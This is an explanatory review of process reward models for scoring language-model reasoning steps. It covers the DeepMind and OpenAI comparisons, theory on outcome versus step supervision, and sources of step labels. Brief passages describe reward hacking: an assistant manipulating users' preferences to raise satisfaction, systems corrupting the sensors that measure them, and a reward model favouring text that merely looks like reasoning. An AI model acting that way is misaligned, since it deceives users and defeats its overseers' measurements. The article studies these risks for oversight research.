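# Process reward models as evaluators of reasoning beyond human demonstrations

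## What is a process reward model, and what is it for?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written piece of reasoning, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers use the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem, or to train the model that writes them. The work began with school and competition mathematics in 2022 and 2023, and had spread to program code, robotics, medicine and software agents by the time of *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

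Researchers are interested in PRMs partly because a good scorer makes a mediocre problem-solver more useful. Their larger hope is that a PRM could supervise reasoning that no person has demonstrated.

### Generators, rewards and evaluators

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. The generator is the model that writes the solution, also called the policy in reinforcement learning papers. A step is a unit of the solution that a reader can judge on its own, which in most of this work means one line. Zheng and colleagues point out that this convention suits algebra, where a new line usually marks a new inference, much better than program code, where a line may mean little apart from the block around it.

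There are two main ways to train a generator after its initial training on large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are solutions that a person wrote or approved, and adjusts the generator to assign them a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes its own attempts instead of learning from demonstrations. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Where no simple rule can produce the reward, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to produce it. "Evaluator" is a general word for any model that scores a generator's solutions.

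### One faulty line, three kinds of reward

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, illustrate their labelling screen with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a generator writes this instead:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
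2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Line 4 is wrong, because twice 7 is 14. Line 5 follows correctly from line 4.

A final-answer reward uses no learned evaluator. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key and returns 0 if, for example, the model's answer is 7 and the key lists 14. This check takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute, but it only works for problems that have an answer key.

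An outcome reward model (ORM) is an evaluator trained on many solutions from the generator, each labeled by whether its final answer was right. Given a new solution, it estimates the probability that the answer is correct, say, 0.1 for the solution above. It can do this even for a problem whose answer nobody has supplied. But the 0.1 applies to the whole solution and is not specific to line 4.

A PRM outputs a number for every line, perhaps 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and then 0.04. Zheng and colleagues write the score of step t as

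r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_1:t)),

where x is the problem, s_1:t is the solution up to and including step t, f_θ is the trained network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. So the network scores line 4 in the light of lines 1 to 3, never in isolation. To get one score for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Here the product has already dropped to about 0.04 by line 4. Five lines at 0.98 each would have come to 0.90.

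The score line 5 should get depends on the labels. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues labelled each line by whether the steps *so far* were correct, so every line after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues supervised their model only up to the first wrong line, so their training data contain no labels for later lines.

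If the last two lines were instead "So 5x = 6x + 14" and "So x = 14", the first would have a sign error. The second would have another, since the equation gives x = −14, and the two errors would cancel. This would be a false positive solution, one that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

| | Answer 7, one slip | Answer 14, two slips that cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final-answer reward | 0 | 1 |
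| ORM | one low score | one high score, if it has learned from its labels |
| PRM | high for lines 1–3, low at line 4 | high for lines 1–3, low at line 4 |

The table describes evaluators that work as intended, though real ones make mistakes. Even an ORM that works as intended would give the high score in the right-hand column, because automatic checks of final answers label such solutions as correct. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own ORM's training data.

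ORMs and PRMs also differ in how they score a partial solution. In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues, an ORM's score after line 3 predicts whether the attempt will end in the right answer, while a PRM's score reflects only whether lines 1 to 3 are correct. A flawless opening to a very hard problem should therefore get a high PRM score and a low ORM score.

"Correct" also means a little more than "true" in these studies. Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked a step as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if it had to be undone before anyone could reach the solution. Lightman and colleagues used three labels (positive, negative and neutral), with neutral covering cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Adding 3 to both sides of line 3 could reasonably be labelled neutral.

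### Why not simply imitate good solutions?

Supervised fine-tuning can only train a model to imitate existing texts, so the model has nothing to imitate if nobody has written a solution to a problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that methods which depend on human demonstrations or judgements are limited by human ability.

A model trained to imitate a thousand solutions can apply the same methods to a new problem, and with enough attempts it will sometimes write a better solution than the people it learned from would have. But imitation gives it no way to tell that solution from the bad ones. An evaluator might provide one, because it needs no target text. If the model produces a valid argument that nobody has written down, a sound evaluator scores it highly, and reinforcement learning makes similar arguments more common. A final-answer reward can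 do some of this too, but only when the answer is already known.

An evaluator can also help without changing the generator. In re-ranking, the generator writes many solutions to one problem, and the evaluator's scores are used to choose which to keep. This is easy to confuse with training the generator. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to pick solutions and left out reinforcement learning on the generator. However, OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning.

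### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this depends on evaluation being easier than generation, an intuition that Sun and colleagues say guides their work. If it is right, an evaluator could stay reliable on problems that the generator mostly fails, and people could supervise work they would struggle to do.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI study, argued in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He notes that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which implies that for a large class of formal problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. He also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Another of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write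 and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

These examples vary in strength. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it isn't evidence that most problems worth solving are like that. Two committees can also agree because they miss the same error. There are also clear counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does. Leike lists several exceptions: it is easier to write your own signature than to authenticate one, work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and it is unclear whether reviewing code is easier than writing it if the reviewer may not run the code. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike returned to the signature example and said that what matters is whether the principle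 holds for the tasks people care about. He thinks it does for academic research.

How hard a solution is to check, compared with how hard it is to find, varies by task, and Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can shift the balance, as when an answer key makes any proposed answer to a competition problem trivial to check. Mathematics should therefore be used with care as an example of easy checking, because the key makes checking easy only after someone has done the hard part, and a PRM has to judge the reasoning without a key.

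Some theory supports this intuition for language models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model whose scores come from a language model's own output probabilities can separate correct from incorrect responses while its probability of writing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor. If that probability started at one in a million and the factor were 3, it would end at three in a million at most, and the model could still be a competent checker. Being able to check responses therefore does not imply being able to produce correct ones. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to learn to check.

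The evidence that checking reasoning is easier than producing it is mixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares six models as checkers of machine-written Olympiad-level proofs. With an ensemble of prompts, a small open model came close to the frontier ones. This supports the claim, because small models are much weaker at solving such problems, though they were also up to 25% less consistent with themselves as checkers. But *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that a leading PRM's score at finding errors fell from 78.3 on an older benchmark to 37.3 on recent, open-ended problems. Outside mathematics, the gap between checking and producing may vanish. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, which is unsurprising if confirming a date takes the same knowledge as supplying it. I'd test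 whether checking is easier on each kind of task before using that claim to justify PRMs.

### Three things that "beyond human" can mean

Papers on this subject often speak of going beyond human supervision, or beyond human level. The phrase covers three different thresholds.

The lowest level is beyond the available demonstrations, where the training data contain no solution to the problem but a competent person could write one. Sun and colleagues' central experiment is at this level, since its hard problems come from a competition dataset with published solutions, which they withheld from training. They motivate the set-up with the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics that are far harder than the problems in the experiment.

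A problem passes the second threshold when no person can solve it, or none can in the time people are willing to spend. Human demonstrations are then unavailable, but people can still label the steps and may be able to check a solution. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve system tackled by a sophisticated form of guessing and checking. Anyone with the coordinates can confirm that a proposed packing fits and that it beats the previous record, but the coordinates alone don't show that no smaller hexagon would work.

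Past the third threshold, people cannot reliably check the work either, so the PRM's own training data becomes unreliable. Zheng and colleagues describe a "human ceiling" in which annotators who cannot tell a subtle error from a correct but novel step will mark some good steps as bad, and the PRM will learn to penalise reasoning because it exceeded the annotators' ability. They also claim that verifying intermediate steps becomes "exponentially harder" than generating the final answer as tasks grow more complex, but they offer no measurement, and they are comparing checking a whole argument with producing only its last line. The underlying worry is still sound. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains how one false intermediate claim can make a proof worthless even though every later inference is locally valid and no error is visible on the surface.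 Even the human labels for *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of work.

The thresholds usually come in this order, but not always. People can easily produce some work that others may be unable to check, such as a forged signature or a deliberately obfuscated program. The thresholds also depend on the person, the time and the tools, so any claim that "a person can check it" should specify which person, and with what help.

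### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging steps on safety grounds before anyone had tested the idea at scale on language models. Their research organisation, Ought (2022), published their essay, "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", while building an AI research assistant. The essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for good final results. At the other, they break the task into pieces that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece. One of the essay's examples of the second approach is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, though they had not watched a series of similar telescopes succeed.

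They give two reasons to prefer process. Some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or making policy, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. And a system optimised for a measured outcome will eventually find unwanted ways to raise the measurement, even corrupting the sensors or institutions that produce it. They claim little originality and mainly credit Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, who was a lead author of the DeepMind study that appeared the same year. The broader idea was also developed outside mathematics. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it through a proposal by Holden Karnofsky to a later version called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

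A PRM carries out only part of this programme. Ought wanted people to understand the role of every component in a system, but a PRM is itself a neural network trained end to end, and it grades whatever steps the generator writes. Its score is also a metric, and a generator trained hard enough to raise it may learn to do so in unwanted ways. Ought conceded a related problem, that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single metric but leaves it with components nobody can interpret.

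Both the essay and the later experiments are motivated by scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably do or judge unaided. Sun and colleagues made this problem testable by asking whether a model can do well on harder tasks when people supervise it only on easier ones.

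## Why judge the steps rather than only the answer?

Checking a final answer against an answer key is easy, but judging every step takes a person's time or a second model. Researchers give four reasons for doing so anyway. The first two experiments to compare the approaches on language models appear to contradict each other, and later theory casts doubt on the most popular of the four reasons.

### Four arguments for judging steps

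The most common argument is that labels on steps carry more information than labels on answers. An ORM's training labels record only whether each solution succeeded, so when one fails, the ORM has to infer which line was wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that this gets harder on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and one more "wrong" label adds very little information. Suppose 95 out of 100 attempts at a problem fail. By the standard measure of information, learning that a particular attempt failed then provides about 0.07 bits. If the attempt has 20 lines and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning where it is adds another 4.3 bits. Step labels add nothing for a fully correct solution, because both kinds of label imply that every line is correct.

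Judging the steps can also catch false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One word problem in the study by Uesato and colleagues asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A generator trained only on final answers correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but a final-answer reward gives it full marks, and training on that reward makes similar solutions more likely. Developers with an answer key can discard wrong answers automatically, but they have no equally easy way to discard bad explanations of right answers, which matters if the reader is a student.

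People can also sometimes check one step of a task that they could not do, or even judge, as a whole. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work on summarising books, in which people judged summaries of parts because judging summaries of full books would have been prohibitively expensive. The system then combined the partial summaries into larger ones. Lightman and colleagues argue that without an answer key, which they expect to be less available in more complex domains, people find out whether a solution is correct by looking for its first mistake. Labelling the steps up to that mistake therefore takes about as much work as labelling the outcome.

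This third argument has exceptions. In chip design, power consumption and chip area are easy to measure, while judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. A single step can also be hard to check. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing the same five balls, all of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one per colour, and answered 5/30. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received and he can return either, so the answer is 10/30. The faulty step looks reasonable unless the reader recounts, and the study's best PRM accepted it.

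The fourth argument is Ought's safety worry, that a system rewarded for results may find unwanted ways to get them. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could earn more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not favour influencing them, though the assistant might still do so. Developers could instead keep an outcome reward and penalise manipulation, but this works only when they recognise it.

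No experiment in this section tests the safety argument directly, and school mathematics gives a model little to tamper with. The argument also assumes that the evaluator endorses what people would endorse. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments included training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with step-quality rewards from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The trained model often produced informal, "thinking-out-loud" text, which suggested that GPT-4o-mini was rewarding a self-questioning style instead of checking whether the intermediate claims were true. This is an impression from reading the outputs, but it shows how a reward for good reasoning could become a reward for text that resembles it.

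### The comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues tested the first two arguments on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answered incorrectly, and trace error, the share of *right-answer* solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace error therefore measures how common false positive solutions are.

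Their most outcome-based generator started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. They call this final-answer reinforcement learning. Their most process-based generator trained without an evaluator learned by imitating the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, each generator wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or re-ranking with an evaluator determined the final answer.

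| Training of the generator | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error | Final-answer error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final-answer RL from five examples | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final-answer RL from five examples | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then final-answer RL | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
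| RL against an ORM from five examples | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Without an evaluator, the two approaches had almost the same final-answer error rate (23.5% against 22.3%). Final-answer training needed far less human input, with one to four tokens of label per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. But it produced worse reasoning, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4%.

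The paper's headline comparison is between a best trace error of 12.4% for models trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based method. The 12.4% comes from the generator that started from five examples. Another generator, which imitated human solutions before training on final answers, had a trace error of 3.7% with the same kind of re-ranking. Imitation with PRM re-ranking, also a process-based method, reached 3.5%, which is lower than the headline 3.8%. Final-answer training therefore led to far more trace errors on its own than it did after the model had imitated human solutions.

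The trace error rates are also imprecise. Raters judged 200 solutions per model and often disagreed about subtle faults in solutions with right answers. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object, the 12.4% could range from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% from 0.5% to 7.1%.

Better reasoning seemed to make the evaluators' confidence more useful. When the system could decline the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the generator trained by imitation, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM. It fell about threefold for the generator trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can estimate its confidence from the steps more reliably when correct answers usually come with correct steps, though they say this needs more investigation.

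### How an ORM can learn to judge steps

The last two rows of the table suggest that step labels are not essential. Reinforcement learning against an ORM gave 12.7% answer error and 3.4% trace error, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the PRM version. On 200 rated solutions, the 0.4-point gap in trace error is less than one solution. How did training against an evaluator built without step labels produce steps that were about as sound?

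Uesato and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared the line-by-line predictions of the outcome reward model (ORM) with both kinds of label. On 913 steps that people had labelled, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

They suspect that judging steps is easier to learn than checking the answer, which would require the outcome reward model (ORM) to solve the problem internally. In arithmetic, an incorrect step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so the ORM can predict the outcome well by learning to notice incorrect steps. It then tends to mark down a solution that reaches the right answer despite an incorrect step, even though that solution is labeled correct.

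Some of the gap between 77% and 85% could arise because the early lines of a solution don't show whether a later line will go wrong, so an ORM will often disagree with its outcome labels there. But the ORM still agreed more with the step labels when the comparison was limited to last lines, where the two labels differ only for false positive solutions. Re-ranking solutions with the ORM also cut the imitation model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Both figures cover only solutions with the right answer, so an evaluator that judged only answers could not have produced this reduction.

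This also helps explain why training against the ORM worked better than training directly on final answers, even though the ORM predicts those answers imperfectly. Starting from five examples, training against the ORM lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. The ORM gave low scores to some of the lucky solutions that an answer check accepts.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely help anyone reach the right answer. In other settings bad behaviour can help, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the condition more precise for evaluators that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If such an evaluator predicts outcomes accurately, and could not have done so before writing, its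 written reasoning must contain information about the outcome. The paper proves that the reasoning must also contain information about the steps when knowing which steps are correct nearly determines the outcome. This guarantee weakens if a solution can succeed despite bad steps or fail despite good ones, and an accurate evaluator may then have learned little about the steps. An ORM is therefore least likely to learn to judge steps where the false positive and safety arguments matter most.

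The two evaluators may also have performed almost equally well because they shared so much training. The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they built the PRM by gently adjusting the trained ORM with those labels.

### The comparison on competition problems

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues ran a larger comparison on MATH, a dataset of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. A generator built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the evaluator chose the highest-scoring one (best-of-N), and a program checked that solution's answer.

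The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the PRM chose among its solutions. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM clearly beat both, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. The PRM led at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results, unlike the PRM's, became slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM overrates.

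This result does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two evaluators learned from different data. The PRM learned from about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most out of each label, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger with no overlap. Training an ORM on the PRM's solutions would have been a poor test, since only about 14% of them reached the correct answer. Training the ORM on a mixture of the two sets did not help.

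They therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less compute. Human labels on this scale would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. The small evaluators learned from identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and differed only in their labels:

- Final-answer labels came from comparing each answer with the key.
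- Outcome labels from the large PRM marked a solution as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- Step labels from the large PRM marked each step up to the first one it rejected.

This design separates the first two arguments. The large PRM's outcome labels penalise false positive solutions but do not locate errors, so any advantage they have over final-answer labels comes mostly from catching false positives. Any further advantage of step labels comes from locating the error. The large PRM's outcome labels produced noticeably better evaluators than final-answer labels did, and step labels beat both at every dataset size. The researchers consider the large PRM's outcome labels the fairer comparison, because they think false positives are arguably overemphasised in MATH.

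This is the best evidence in either study that the location of an error is useful in itself. Its main weakness is that a PRM supplied the labels, so they include the PRM's mistakes. It also measures only how often the chosen solution has the right answer, so unlike the GSM8K study, it doesn't show whether that solution's reasoning was sound.

An "alignment tax" is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues conclude from the PRM's lead that process supervision has a *negative* alignment tax, since they regard it as safer and it also got more answers right. If this held generally, competitive pressure would push developers towards the safer method. But the study measured only performance. The claim about safety is the fourth argument above, which they support with reasoning and not with an experiment. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the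 result extends beyond mathematics. The comparison also leaves out the work of labeling, since people supplied 800,000 labels for the PRM, while an automatic check produced the ORM's.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI think their results differ from those of the GSM8K study by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind mainly because the amounts of supervision differed. In the small-scale OpenAI experiment, step supervision did better than outcome supervision whenever both covered the same solutions, but a small amount of step supervision performed only about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels after cleaning, roughly one-eightieth as many as OpenAI. On this account, they found a tie because they compared a little step supervision with a lot of outcome supervision.

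That explanation fits the data, but other differences could have contributed. The OpenAI study also used harder problems and a stronger model, and its small-scale results suggest only that the stronger model isn't necessary. An ORM can probably learn to recognise bad steps more easily on grade-school problems, where the steps are simple. And the DeepMind PRM began as an ORM, which would have narrowed any gap.

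Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision needed less data in the DeepMind study, while Uesato and colleagues say that outcome supervision needed less "label supervision". They may be counting different things. Final answers are much shorter than the written solutions used for imitation, but among the evaluators, the ORM learned from about 680,000 solutions (96 per training problem), while the PRM's step labels covered only 1,560. Since the PRM started from the ORM, it had in effect used both datasets.

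More recent evidence makes the PRM's advantage look less general. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares ORMs and PRMs across 14 domains. Among evaluators that output only a score, the ORM did as well as the PRM. Among evaluators that write a judgement, the PRM was not competitive, and the ORM was the most reliable of all four types. The paper attributes the PRMs' results to errors in the step labels, which came from a language model, and to long solutions in which the generator makes a mistake and later corrects it. The finding is therefore partly about model-generated labels. It also suggests that knowing where an error is helps only if the labels locate it correctly, and that stopping at the first error suits older, shorter solutions better than ones that correct themselves.

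### Does learning from outcomes need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes only modestly more data than learning from steps, although the information argument seems to imply that it must take far more.

A task can be modeled as a Markov decision process with H steps. At each step, an agent takes an action, receives a reward that depends only on its current state and that action, and moves to a new state. The learner has a fixed set of n recorded attempts. Under process supervision it sees the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total reward for each attempt.

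Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, such that the predicted rewards along each recorded attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then treats these predictions as if they were real step rewards. For a new policy π, the error in its estimated average reward is at most on the order of

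H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

|R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts do. Under this bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grows with H cubed, whereas earlier analyses allowed it to grow exponentially with H. Existing algorithms for step rewards also depend on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to polynomial factors in H.

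This is surprising because errors in the guessed step rewards could cancel out. Suppose every attempt starts with opening A or B, passes through the same midpoint, and finishes with ending C or D. The learner might overrate A by 0.3 and underrate C by 0.3, and still get the total for A–C exactly right. But if the data also includes A–D and B–C, matching their totals requires underrating D by 0.3 and overrating B by 0.3. The total for B–D, which the learner has never seen, is then also exactly right. The individual step rewards are still wrong, but the errors no longer affect any comparison between complete attempts. The proof extends this idea to many steps and noisy estimates.

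The example depends on different openings leading to the same state. In a chain of thought, the state is everything written so far, so a solution that opens with A never reaches the same state as one that opens with B. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model chooses one token at a time, their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, which can be enormous. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is more than 3,000 times as likely to write the complete solution. The theorem still holds, but a coverage value this large makes its guarantee too loose to be of much use for either outcome or process supervision.

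The theorem also assumes that the total reward is a *sum* of step rewards, whereas a proof is valid only if every step is. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, for sums, learning from outcome labels requires an additional factor of H in data, where H is the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. For tasks where an attempt counts only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage, which is about a million for 20 steps. If each step offers two choices and only one sequence of choices succeeds, almost every random attempt scores 0 and provides almost no information. Step labels would identify the right choice at each point after a few attempts.

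Reasoning problems usually have more than one valid solution, so they aren't as bad as this worst case. But the all-or-nothing objective is closer than a sum to how people judge a proof. Gathering new data during training doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from outcomes can be efficient under a related coverage condition, but it also constructs a two-step task in which outcome rewards require exponentially more data than step rewards. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, predicts a more moderate gap for training evaluators. For solutions of n steps, none of them redundant, outcome labels need about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels. For 20 steps this is about 6.7. The thesis reports measuring a ratio of 6.7, but notes that this is also compatible with the result of Jia and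 colleagues.

So the theorem weakens the information argument where rewards add up and attempts share states, but it has much less bearing on written proofs. It barely affects the other three arguments. It assumes that the recorded total is the exact sum of the true step rewards, which rules out false positive solutions because an attempt with a bad step would have a lower total. An answer key doesn't provide that total, so the Tyrion solution gets the same mark as a clean one, however much data the learner has. Sample size also has no bearing on whether people find steps easier to check or whether outcome rewards encourage tampering.

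Jia and colleagues also examine a practical compromise, computing step rewards from outcomes. A generator samples several rollouts (continuations to the end) from a partial solution, and the share that succeed estimates how promising the partial solution is. Many systems reward a step by the success rate after it, roughly what reinforcement learning researchers call a Q-function. The alternative is to reward the *advantage*, the change in the success rate that the step causes. Jia and colleagues prove that training on the exact advantage always leads to the same best policy as the true reward, while training on the Q-function can lead to a worse one.

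In a two-step example, one first step leads to a position from which every continuation succeeds 60% of the time. Another leads to a position from which the current generator always fails, although one available next step is certain to succeed. Adding up success rates gives the first route 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the second, with the right next step, 0 + 1 = 1.0, so training favours the worse route. If the current generator normally takes the first route, its success rate at the start is 0.6. Adding up the advantages, which are the changes in success rate at each step, then gives the first route 0 and the second −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so training favours the solution that the generator could not yet find.

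## Where do the labels for each step come from?

A PRM is trained on solutions with labeled steps, so its scores can only estimate what those labels measure. People produced the first labels by reading solutions line by line. That is slow and expensive, so most later datasets use labels from a program or a second model. These automatic labels often measure something other than correctness, and most depend on a known final answer, which unsolved problems lack.

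### Human labels

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues published with their study. Labellers marked 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions. The researchers dropped the quality-control questions and any step a labeller could not finish judging, then trained their PRM on the remaining 800,000 or so labels, which cover 12,000 problems.

The labels were positive, negative and neutral, and the paper defines neutral in two ways. The main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. The summary of the labelling instructions calls a step neutral if it is correct and reasonable but contains only easily checked computation, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. A misleading step would presumably be negative under the second definition. Under either definition, the labels mix whether a step is true with whether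 it helps. This matters less because the researchers got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive.

In an early phase, labellers judged several candidate next steps at each point and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. Solutions often fell into long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. That phase supplied about 5% of the labels. For the rest, the generator wrote complete solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

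Most of these solutions were wrong but "convincing", meaning that the current PRM rated them highly. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so labelling them should improve it more than labelling obvious failures. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds.

Their estimate that this selection makes data 2.6 times as efficient comes from a simulation without human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For training, the researchers chose 80% wrong solutions, taking those it scored highest, and filled the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. The large PRM then labelled them, and the researchers compared how quickly new evaluators improved with more selected data and with more random data. If the estimate carried over to human labels, 800,000 selected labels would be as useful as roughly two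 million random ones. But the gain seemed to weaken at the largest dataset size. When the researchers retrained the small PRM between rounds, as they had done with the human data, the process became unstable and the results didn't improve.

### What the labellers already knew

The labellers for PRM800K saw the correct final answer to every problem, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators more help by showing them a full reference solution from the GSM8K dataset next to the generator's attempt. The annotators then marked the first major mistake.

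This help makes the task much easier. In the previous section's problem about two bags of coloured balls, the generator answered 5/30, but the right answer is 10/30. A labeller who can see the right answer knows that some line must be wrong and can keep recounting until they find it, whereas a labeller without the answer has to think to question a step that looks fine. Neither study reports how accurate its labellers would have been without help.

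People disagreed on the labels even with help. Uesato and colleagues used grade-school problems but still removed about 20% of their data because annotators agreed too little with one another or had flagged a problem as ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who matched the researchers' judgements on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and kept checking them with questions mixed into the work.

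So both datasets record how well people check reasoning about problems that someone has already solved. Selecting convincing wrong solutions also depends on the answer key, which is needed to identify which highly rated solutions are wrong. A PRM trained on these labels may still work on unsolved problems, but the labels are not evidence that people can supervise work on such problems.

### Labels from rollouts

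Rollouts, the continuations that a generator samples from a partial solution, can take the place of the human labeller. To label step t, a program has the generator finish the solution K times from that point and compares each final answer with the key. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) built its dataset this way, using the estimate

c_t = (number of the K continuations that reach the known answer) / K.

If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, c_t is 0.75. A soft label trains the PRM to predict 0.75. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so here it would be 1. Math-Shepherd used hard labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on a small test set. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

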